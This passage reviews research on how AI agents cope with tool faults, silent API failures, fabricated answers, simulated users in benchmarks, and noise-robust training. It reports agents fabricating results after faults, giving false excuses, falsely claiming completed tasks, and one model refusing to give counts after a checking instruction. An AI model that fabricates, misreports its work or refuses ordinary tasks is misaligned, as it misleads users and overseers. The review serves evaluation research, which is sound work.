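In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both visible and silent failures with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks. They ran every task without faults and with four kinds of fault. The table shows nine models' average recovery rate, counting only runs in which the agent met the fault. The models include GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their prompt warned them that tools could fail.

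| Fault | What the agent has to do | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, clears on a retry | Repeat the call | 81% |
| Visible, persists | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | 38% |
| Silent, clears on a retry | Notice the bad result, then repeat the call | 28% |
| Silent, persists | Notice the bad result, then use another tool or stop | 18% |

Removing the error message lowered recovery by 54 percentage points, even when repeating the call would have fixed the problem. The models clearly can repeat a call, so most of this difference probably comes from their not noticing the failure. The gap is smaller for persistent faults, mainly because the models did badly even when they could see the error.

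### Ways to notice a silent failure

Repeating a lookup exposes a false record only if the second reply differs from the first. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested faults that return the same wrong number every time. Agents had to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions, but the catalogue mishandled the request, for example by ignoring a condition. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. Sending every call twice left the rate almost unchanged, at 74.4%.

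A consistency check can expose such a fault. Suppose a catalogue has 120 liver samples, 30 of them from donors over 60. The agent can query the number of samples from donors over 60 and the number from all other donors, which must add up to 120. If the tool ignores the age condition, it returns 120 for both queries, and the agent can detect the fault from the impossible total of 240.

Agents can overdo the checking, though. When Dip and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to run this check itself, its rate of wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 2.5%, but its accuracy on tasks without faults also fell, from 98.6% to 29.2%, apparently because it mostly refused to give a count. The open models, by contrast, still reported a count in 64.4% of runs after an automatic warning that it had failed the check.

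An agent can also compare the result with a second source, such as a receipt that shows an economy fare. But agents often trust the tool over better information. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), models could answer 85–94% of the questions without a tool. When a tool gave them a corrupted result, they adopted it on about half of the questions they had otherwise answered correctly.

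### Noticing, acting and recovering

Kraishan injected four faults into multi-turn function-calling tasks and recorded separately whether the agent noticed the fault, changed its next action and recovered. Three of the faults produce an error message. The fourth silently corrupts a value, for example by changing a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list. The six models tested were a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

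To measure whether the agent noticed a failure, another language model read the tool's result and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human's on 86% of 92 runs.

| Fault | Runs in which it occurred | Noticed | Recovered | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out | 99% | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
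| Missing tool | 71% | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 74% | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Corrupted value | 97% | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |
| No fault | – | 26.8% | 63.3% | Not measured | 0.0 |

Agents noticed the three visible faults equally often, although each calls for a different response. They noticed corrupted values much less often, and the 58.8% figure overstates how often they did, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs in which the call had succeeded. If they would have reported a problem in the same share of faulty runs anyway, they noticed about 44% of the corrupted values, (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), compared with about 88% of the visible errors.

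Corrupted values nevertheless barely affected recovery, which Kraishan judges by the final state of the environment. An agent that reads a wrong fuel level and reports it to the driver doesn't change that state, so it can count as having recovered even though it misinformed the user.

Noticing a fault didn't clearly improve recovery. Agents that noticed recovered in 55.6% of runs, compared with 55.7% for agents that didn't. These figures combine different types of fault. For the same type of fault, agents that noticed did somewhat better, but part of this advantage comes from differences between the models.

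After a fault, agents sometimes called the same tool at least three times in a row, in up to 22.2% of runs. They usually changed the arguments, so most weren't stuck in a loop. Exact repetition occurred in less than 2% of runs. Kraishan didn't measure repeated calls in clean runs, where an agent might have good reason to use one tool several times, such as to read several files, so it is unclear how much of the repetition the faults caused.

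The reasoning models noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10 points more often. Recovery rates were about the same. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, since an agent that recognised a fault and tried something else without mentioning it would count as not having noticed. The comparison also covers only three pairs of models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

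### Runs in which the fault never occurs

Any tool call could trigger a time-out or a corrupted value, so these faults occurred in almost every run. A missing tool or renamed parameter affects only one tool, and in more than a quarter of runs the agent didn't call that tool after the fault was ready. Kraishan excluded all 226 runs in which the planned fault never occurred.

Such runs are effectively clean runs, and including them makes a fault look less harmful. If Kraishan had kept them and they had ended like other clean runs, recovery with a missing tool would have been about 47% instead of 40%, and the apparent loss would have been 17 points instead of 23. Including them could also make agents seem to handle one fault better than another only because it occurs less often.

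Leaving these runs out can also bias the result, as in the comparison of agent frameworks by Iannillo and colleagues. An agent that never called the tool may already have gone wrong, so the remaining runs may be more likely to succeed. Comparing them with all clean runs would again understate the fault's effect. A fairer baseline would include only clean runs in which the agent made the call that would have triggered the fault.

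### Invented answers

After a fault, an agent can report a result it never obtained, which is worse than failing. Kaynar and colleagues measured this behavior in 2,100 runs of their 30 tasks, using four agents and nine types of fault. When a fault persists, the agent has to find the alternative route built into the task.

Agents gave the correct answer in 45.6% of these runs and failed honestly in 37.1%. In the other 17.3%, the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication. The table gives the percentages for each fault.

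| Fault | Effect of a retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | Still partial | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | Same damage | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Time-out | Works half the time | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
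| Script error | Fails again | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

Agents fabricated by far the most when tools returned partial results. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the danger. In 17 of the 324 runs with this fault, the agent never made the targeted call, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. Kaynar and colleagues counted all of these runs when calculating the rate. If none of them ended in fabrication, the rate among runs where the agent received partial data was about 56%.

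In another experiment, the researchers kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. Misleading data therefore caused some of the fabrication, but agents also fabricated answers when the tool's output made the failure explicit.

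Some of these wrong answers may be ordinary mistakes, because an agent that adds up correct data wrongly also counts as having fabricated its answer. Kaynar and colleagues also ran every task without faults but don't report how often those runs ended in a wrong answer, so it is unclear how much of the 17.3% the faults caused.

They attribute fabrication to what they call silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts damaged data when it first sees it and builds its answer on it. In 91% of the runs where a partial-result or malformed-output fault occurred, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. This is consistent with agents not noticing the damage, but a repeated call would have returned similar damage anyway, so the agent needed a different source.

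Written reasoning seems to reduce fabrication. When the same agents had to act without it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. The agents apparently used their written reasoning to question data that looked incomplete.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found a sharper contrast between visible and silent failures. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that it could answer only with a tool, and the tool never returned a usable value. The model always admitted the failure when the tool reported an error, but when the tool reported success, it responded dishonestly in up to 45.3% of cases, depending on the fault. In those cases it either presented a value or gave a false excuse, such as claiming that a rule prevented it from sharing the information.

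The fabrication rate was highest when the tool had replaced values with "[REDACTED]". Some of these cases may be fairly harmless, because a response counts as fabricated even if it just repeats the unusable text as the answer.

Truncated results, by contrast, led to dishonest responses in only 3.5% of cases, which seems to contradict the high rate for partial results in Kaynar and colleagues' study. The rates probably differ because Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, which left the model with nothing to report, whereas a model given half a table of sales can calculate a plausible total.

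### Checking the answer before the user sees it

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a "Monitor", which adds a check of the agent's final answer. A program looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and recalculates sums and averages where it can. A language model then checks whether the answer addresses the right question. If the answer fails, the agent gets one chance to revise it. An earlier version instead asked a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated, and rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

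With the Monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The final check may not account for all of the improvement, because the Monitor also includes a stronger language model that advises the agent during the run once an error has appeared, and its prompt explains which faults persist and how to recover from them. The researchers don't report a test of the final check alone.

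The Monitor helped much less with partial results, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If an agent receives half the rows and sums them, the total passes the Monitor's checks because it matches the rows the agent received. To catch this mistake, the Monitor would need the expected row count.

### Silent failures in real tools

The silent faults in these experiments are artificial. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looked for real ones in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific databases and software. A language model compared each tool's website, documentation and programming interface (API) and listed possible gaps. An agent then ran queries designed to expose them. Two of the researchers manually reviewed 198 test cases from 15 tools and confirmed 91 failures.

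They traced 52 failures to the APIs and 25 to wrappers, the code that connects an API to the agent. In most tools, the main problem was that one of these layers passed on only part of what the database offers:

- EMDB, an archive of molecular structures, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000. An agent can mistake these for the full set.
- The API of BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, returns quality scores for each genome, but the wrapper drops them.
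- ClinicalTrials.gov states on its website when a trial has posted no results. The agent receives only a success status and an empty field.

The division between APIs and wrappers is approximate. For example, Singh and colleagues list one missing function of KEGG, a database of biological pathways, as a wrapper problem, although they write that the API lacks it too. Some of the 91 cases are just functions that agents can't use, which needn't lead to a wrong answer.

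The audit shows that partial results, the most harmful fault in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, are realistic, and suggests that injected faults are often too brief. A limit of 1,000 results applies to every search, so an agent can't avoid it by retrying, whereas Kraishan's corrupted values disappear after one call.

The study by Singh and colleagues does not show how common silent failures are. The 91 failures are 46% of the test cases, but the researchers built those cases around suspected problems and chose tools in which they had found some. They warn against treating the proportions as typical. To estimate frequency, researchers would need a random sample of the calls that agents make in ordinary use.

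Dip and colleagues found similar behaviour in other APIs, with at least one silent failure in 11 of the 15 public research APIs they tested. Ten of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined commercial services. One people-search service found 28,417 people for the job level "vp" but returned no results and no error for "vice_president". It also ignored a company-size range written with a hyphen instead of a comma, and returned the same 160,884 people as a search without a range. *SilentProbe* points out that none of the five types of tool noise in *AgentNoiseBench* covers a filter that the tool silently ignores.

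In full agent runs on such services, models detected the failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. Li and colleagues deliberately made these cases hard by choosing parameters whose accepted values the documentation doesn't fully list. They are affiliated with Monid, whose platform they used to reach the services, but they have released the transcripts and a record of each call.

### What a success rate hides

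In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar success rates, answering correctly in 67.6% and 62.9% of runs with faults. But Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated an answer in 19.0% of these runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4. About half of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures therefore misled the user, compared with about one in six of DeepSeek-V4's.

False claims of success are common in customer-service tests too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of *τ²-Bench*. In domains where only the agent can act, it claimed to have completed the task in 45–48% of failed runs. In phone support, the figure was only 3%, possibly because the customer can see whether the phone works.

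A success rate can also include runs in which the agent misinformed the user, as with the wrong fuel level. Even a grader that checks the answer can miss such a mistake if its expected answer comes from the same faulty tool. For example, if a benchmark's expected count of matching entries came from EMDB's capped search, an agent that reported 1,000 would pass.

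## Whether simulated users stand in for real ones

Tests with user noise use a language model to simulate a difficult customer, and the simulation can be poor. If an agent's success rate falls, the noise may have exposed a weakness in the agent, or the simulator may have left out part of what the customer wanted. A rate that barely falls could mean that the agent is robust or that the simulated customer was not very difficult.

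Like unsolvable tasks, the simulator's mistakes can make a robust agent look sensitive to noise. If they ruin 5% of the clean runs and 15% of the noisy ones, an agent that would otherwise solve 70% of the tasks in both conditions scores seven points lower in the noisy condition.

Simulators could make more mistakes under noise because their role becomes harder. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search hospital records, reruns conversations in which the simulator made an error. In 41.8% of these errors, the simulated user left out a necessary detail, and in 19.5% it ended the conversation too early. Correcting one error sometimes introduced another because the simulator had too many instructions to follow, and simulating noise adds more instructions. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) found that simulated users in *τ-bench*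 typically depart from their instructions late in a conversation, so noise that makes conversations longer could lead to more departures.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which traces the causes of failed *τ²-Bench* runs, reports an extreme case. With one simulation method built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the agent succeeded in only 7% of runs, but the simulated user caused 94% of the failures. When the same model simulated the user without a special method, the agent succeeded in 40% of runs. Excluding failures caused by the simulated user or the test environment raised both success rates to 53%.

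In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang and colleagues suggest that user noise may have reduced agents' performance less than tool noise did because the user simulator varies from run to run and is hard to control.

### People in place of the simulator

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in *τ-bench* with 451 adults recruited in the United States. (This is a different team from the one that created *AgentRobustBench*.) They collected three conversations for each of the 165 airline and retail tasks, 495 in all, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

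The models were more polite and more uniform than the people. The table compares the participants with GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and postcode, and later couldn't say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said unprompted that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Simulators also tended to give more details at the start and to suggest an alternative when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were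 more likely to complain or repeat themselves.

The agent solved 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but less often with all four models trained specifically to simulate users or sound human. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those models' trouble following complicated instructions. A simulator can raise the agent's score by being too easy and lower it by making mistakes, so a score that matches the human one may be the result of the two errors cancelling out.

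The human figure is also an imperfect standard, because some participants probably misread their instructions or didn't try very hard. The researchers used GPT-5 to remove poor conversations, but it agreed with a human reviewer on only 43 of 51 test cases. Part of the gap between people and simulators may therefore come from careless role-playing rather than the vagueness of a customer with a real problem.

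To compare simulators, the researchers combined six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four scores cover behaviour, one covers the agent's success rate, and one covers the user's ratings of the agent. For a behaviour with rate *M* in the simulator and *H* in people, the score is

200 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the overall index of realism, while groups of people compared with one another averaged 92.7. A stronger model wasn't necessarily a more realistic user, as Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. On politeness alone, GPT-4o scored about 48.

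One small experiment, on 50 tasks, bears directly on user noise. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back, and show frustration after errors. It expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, up from 7%, while people did so in 6%. Emotional language fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, despite the instruction to show frustration. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A prompt like this can exaggerate one trait and fail to produce another, so the name of a noise type is weak evidence of what the agent faced.

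### Different simulators and different speakers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model simulating the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks of *τ-bench*, the average success rate over three runs was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This nine-point spread is larger than the average loss of about seven points that *AgentNoiseBench* found from user noise on *τ²-Bench*.

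They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups. Each participant attempted four of 18 tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks for each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times, from zero to five, the agent solved the task in five runs with a simulated user.

The table gives the agent's success rate with each group (in percent) and the calibration error (in percentage points), which is the average gap between success with people and with the simulator across the six levels. The agent's average success rate with the simulator is 50% by design.

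| Group | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

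The agent did 11 points worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with a single simulated customer gives one success rate for everybody, so it can't reveal such a gap. The researchers can't determine how much of the gap comes from dialect itself, because they recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and only Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

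Simulated runs were also an inaccurate measure of how hard individual tasks were. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants on tasks it never solved with a simulated user, and with only 39.0% on tasks it solved in three of five simulated runs.

Some of this miscalibration probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They used the same five simulated runs of each task to sort the tasks into difficulty levels and to measure the simulator's success rate. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task fails all five runs about a third of the time, and the task then counts as impossible. A second batch of conversations with the same simulator would have given less extreme results. Each level also has only three tasks, or 15 simulated runs. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 changed level, and chance alone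 would have moved some of them.

Prompts that described the customer's background had mixed effects. Giving the simulator an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

People and simulators also seem to cause different failures. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone in 62% of those with people and 40% of those with simulators. Such judgements depend heavily on the tasks and the rules for assigning blame. *CUEing User Simulators* attributes only 21% of failures with human users on *τ²-Bench* to the user.

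### Whether simulators follow their instructions

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how exactly a simulator follows its instructions, which it can do without behaving like a person. They ran 375 customer-service tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent and seven simulators. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several criteria based on the simulated user's private instructions, such as not giving information before the agent asks for it, and then checked every conversation against them. The fidelity score is the share of runs in which the simulator met all its criteria.

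| Simulator | Agent's success rate | Fidelity | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | $0.025 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | $0.018 |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | $0.014 |

The same agent's success rate varied by 15 points, and in 24.4% of its successful runs the simulator had broken at least one instruction. In a phone-support task, Qwen3.6-35B, simulating the user, opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent should have had to ask for the name and number. In another, Gemma-26B said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. It also reported that a picture message had gone through, although the last check had shown a failure.

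These errors differ widely in how much they affect the score. In 134 runs the simulator abandoned or changed its goal, which lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 points on average. Giving information too early was much more common, with 480 cases, but it lowered success by only four points, and in many comparisons the agent did better. It also made the agent's work easier, with about one fewer tool call in successful runs.

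Early disclosure is a serious problem for a benchmark with vague users because it can remove the noise without the score showing it. An agent that never asks questions would then look robust to ambiguity. Early disclosure isn't necessarily unrealistic, though, since plenty of real customers give their name and number before anyone asks.

The fidelity scores are uncertain. The same model wrote and applied the criteria, and each simulator attempted each task only once. In phone support, Jain and Sandhu could also check the simulator's actions with a program. It found 54 runs in which the simulated user had skipped a required action, and in 23 of them the model had judged every criterion met.

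### Testing the tests of simulators

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can check user simulators in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They started from real sessions in which people worked with an agent on things like web apps and games. A language model summarised each user's goal, requirements and manner, and a simulator then played that user with a new agent. They ran each session once normally and once with a deliberate defect in the simulator.

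The ten defects included simulated users pursuing a different goal, forgetting their requirements, stopping too early, stating every requirement at the start, approving broken work and favouring one agent. A set of metrics passed the test for a defect if at least one metric gave the defective runs a reliably lower score.

The metrics from three earlier projects, SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together, detected six, five and six of the ten planted defects, respectively. None detected when the simulator favoured one agent. Their combined scores were higher for simulators that approved broken work than for normal ones. In a run with no planted defect, a simulated user who was supposed to build a channel about alternate history chose internet mysteries instead, but still received full marks for keeping to its goal on two of the older metrics.

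The researchers' metrics detected all ten defects, but detection is a fairly weak test, and the same team designed both the defects and the metrics. For stopping too early, their best metric scored the normal run higher in only 56% of pairs. This defect even improved the score for how closely simulated users resemble the real population, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real users do and cutting it off brought the average closer to theirs. The metrics were also poor at picking out good individual runs. For defects in the user's goal, requirements or manner, the strictest published threshold accepted only 10% of the normal runs, along with 5% of the defective ones.

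A noise benchmark therefore has to check whether each simulated user kept the goal and the facts while showing the intended noise, rather than rely on one overall realism score.

### The case for simulators

Simulators make large comparisons affordable. Testing 24 agents on 165 tasks, four times each, with and without noise, takes 31,680 conversations. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need nine or ten minutes per task, and at that rate people would spend about 5,000 hours. Gemma-31B could simulate all the customers for about $550 at the August 2026 prices in *UserProxyBench*. Experimenters could also rerun the whole test after correcting a mistake.

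Some simulators are much more reliable than the examples above suggest. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark in the same family as *τ-bench*, annotators found that only 4 of 194 conversations contained errors that could make a task fail. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent with several simulators, and the agent's scores on the two success measures varied little between them, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points. These results probably depend on how much freedom the simulated user has. A user who mainly answers specific questions has fewer ways to go wrong than one who has to stay impatient for 20 turns.

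Unrealistic behaviour doesn't always distort success rates. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels and compared the agent's success with people to its success with each simulator. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low overall index of 61.9, but its average gap from people was only 8.6 points. The average gap between one group of people and another was 8.1 points.

Measuring the loss from noise is also easier than measuring absolute success. If a cooperative simulator adds ten points to the success rate both with and without noise, the measured loss is still correct. But nobody has established that the bias is the same in both conditions. Both studies with people used ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether a contradictory person does as much harm as a contradictory simulator.

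They also used one agent each, so they can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues have some evidence from their software and design sessions. They ranked nine agents by how satisfied simulated users seemed and compared the result with a ranking from real users. Of the six simulators, the one that matched the real-user ranking most closely agreed with it on about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents, and the one with the highest overall score agreed on about 26. The same language model judged satisfaction in both rankings, which may have inflated the agreement.

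Simulators therefore seem adequate for finding large differences between agents and for discovering how agents fail. There is much weaker evidence that they can detect small differences or estimate how much an agent's performance would drop with real users.

### Checks for a user-noise benchmark

**Simulator errors by noise type.** A benchmark should report how often the simulator makes a serious mistake in clean runs and under each kind of noise. For clean tasks, *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark based on *τ-bench*, already reports the share of runs with any simulator error and the share with an error that changed the result, for each combination of simulator and agent. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts such tests to Southeast Asian languages, also records whether a serious error helped or hindered the agent, which matters because the two kinds partly cancel in an average.

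As with tool faults, the same review should record whether the noise occurred. Where possible, a program should check this, for example by comparing the customer's claims with the actions on the phone. Benchmark developers can then publish the loss both with and without the faulty runs, since the agent's behaviour may have caused some of the simulator's mistakes.

Experimenters should measure the drop in an agent's score from user noise separately with at least two or three simulators from different developers. If contradictory users lower the score by 4 points with one simulator and 12 with another, the benchmark can't give a precise figure for the drop. It may still show that contradiction lowers scores more than small talk does, if this is true with each simulator.

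Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. To test user noise, some participants would need clear instructions and others would have to leave out details or change their minds. In *AgentNoiseBench*, the average score on *τ²-Bench* falls from 63.6% without noise to 56.5% with it. An 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size would require more than 700 conversations in each condition, which would take about 230 hours of participants' time for one agent. Somewhat fewer would be enough if both conditions used the same tasks.

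Participants should include speakers of different varieties of English and should say whether the agent solved their problem. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had marked as failures. Some participants probably missed a wrong database entry, but in other cases the grader may have rejected a good solution.

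## Whether training or clearer error messages reduce the losses

Researchers can learn why agents fail under noise by changing one thing and testing again. If extra training or a different error message restores success, the task was solvable and the agent lacked a skill or a cue. If the change doesn't help, either the task is unsolvable or the researchers chose the wrong change.

Any training that makes an agent better at the tasks will probably also raise its score under noise. To show that practice with noise helped, a study therefore has to find that the noise-trained agent scores higher under noise than one that received similar training without noise.

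### NoisyAgent

Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Learning to Act under Noise* using NoisyAgent, their reinforcement learning method. The model attempts each task many times, an evaluator gives each attempt a reward *r*, and training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. An attempt's advantage measures how far it is above or below average, and is usually *r* minus the task's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation.

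NoisyAgent runs some attempts at each task with noise and the others without, and calculates the advantages separately:

Â_clean = (r − μ_clean) / σ_clean

Â_noisy = (r − μ_noisy) / σ_noisy

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose six of eight clean attempts succeed, but only two of eight noisy ones. With a single mean and standard deviation for all 16 attempts, every success would have an advantage of 1 and every failure −1. With separate ones for each group, a noisy success gets 1.73 and a clean success only 0.58, so the model learns most from the attempts that succeeded despite the noise.

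Training starts without noise. Whenever the gap between the clean and noisy success rates falls below 0.05, the software makes the noise stronger and adds more noisy attempts, up to half of the total. But a weak model can also have a small gap. Before any training, Qwen3-8B solved 1.75% of the clean travel tasks and 0.75% of the noisy ones.

The table gives the success rates of Qwen3-32B in percent. "Ordinary" is the best of three standard reinforcement-learning methods without noise.

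| Tasks | Noisy: untrained | Noisy: ordinary | Noisy: NoisyAgent | Clean: untrained | Clean: ordinary | Clean: NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.1 | 38.2 | 43.2 | 49.1 | 58.6 | 60.3 |
| Airline | 31.5 | 39.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| Phone support | 26.5 | 39.3 | 43.4 | 28.9 | 43.9 | 45.4 |
| Food delivery | 19.5 | 24.0 | 28.8 | 23.0 | 27.8 | 29.0 |
| In-store | 14.8 | 19.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
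| Travel | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 9.8 |

Ordinary training raised scores on noisy tasks but hardly changed how sensitive the model was to noise. In retail, the relative drop in score under noise was 37% before training, 34–36% after ordinary training and 28% with NoisyAgent. On the noisy tasks, NoisyAgent beat the best ordinary method by 1.3 to 6.5 points in all six domains with both Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B.

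The models trained with NoisyAgent also scored higher in all twelve comparisons on the clean tasks, but only by 0.5 to 2 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that training with noise improves decision-making in general. That may be right, but the comparisons involve only two such models, and one lucky training run could raise a model's scores in several domains at once.

In food delivery, NoisyAgent scored 28.8% with noise and 29.0% without, so noise at this strength can't have made many of the tasks the model could otherwise solve unsolvable.

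Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method and retrained Qwen3-8B. These are its success rates on food delivery, in percent:

| Training | Noisy | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.5 | 22.3 |
| Same noise strength throughout | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| No noise | 16.0 | 21.3 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| No training | 11.8 | 13.8 |

Mixing clean and noisy attempts clearly mattered, since a model trained only on noisy attempts barely improved. The benefit of gradually increasing the noise is less certain, because a difference of 1.5 points over 400 runs could easily be chance. No test kept the mixture but used a single average, so it is unclear how much the separate advantages contribute.

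The transcripts suggest that the untrained Qwen3-8B often failed because it didn't act on facts it already had. This happened in 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the trained model solved. In one noisy retail task, a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders. The untrained model identifies her, finds both orders and gets her confirmation, but then recommends desk lamps and never makes the return. The trained model makes both returns. However, Chen and colleagues compared the trained model only with the untrained one here, so ordinary training might have fixed the same problem.

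### Familiar noise and familiar tasks

*Learning to Act under Noise* shares eight of its twelve authors with *AgentNoiseBench*, and its training noise closely resembles the benchmark's test noise. In training, users are ambiguous, inconsistent or redundant, and an appendix adds out-of-scope requests. Tools fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant results, where "misleading" includes wrong facts, which *AgentNoiseBench* treats as a separate type. The results therefore show that agents can learn to handle the kinds of noise they trained on, but don't show whether they would handle unfamiliar kinds.

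The models may also have been tested on tasks they had trained on. The main text describes training on synthetic tasks, but according to an appendix, the models in the main comparison trained on tasks from *τ²-Bench* and *VitaBench*. The appendix doesn't mention holding any out for testing, and the retail scores are consistent with four runs of all 114 *τ²-Bench* tasks. Some of the improvement over the untrained model may therefore come from familiarity with the test tasks. This is less of a problem for the comparison with models given ordinary training, provided that they trained on the same tasks.

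### Training with randomised perturbations

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou and colleagues left some perturbations out of training and then tested on them. Their method, ToolRL-DR, borrows domain randomisation from robotics. A robot trained in simulations with many different textures and levels of friction is more likely to cope with the real world, because real conditions are more likely to fall within the range it has practised on.

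The training experiment started with ToolRL, an existing method that trains a model on about 4,000 clean examples of tool use. One version replaced these with examples containing the 16 perturbations that change only the request or the list of tools, so errors returned by a tool never appeared in training. A second version kept about half of the examples clean. The table gives the accuracy of the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in percent.

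| Training | Clean | Reworded text | Extra wrong tool | Misleading names and costs | Error on first call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
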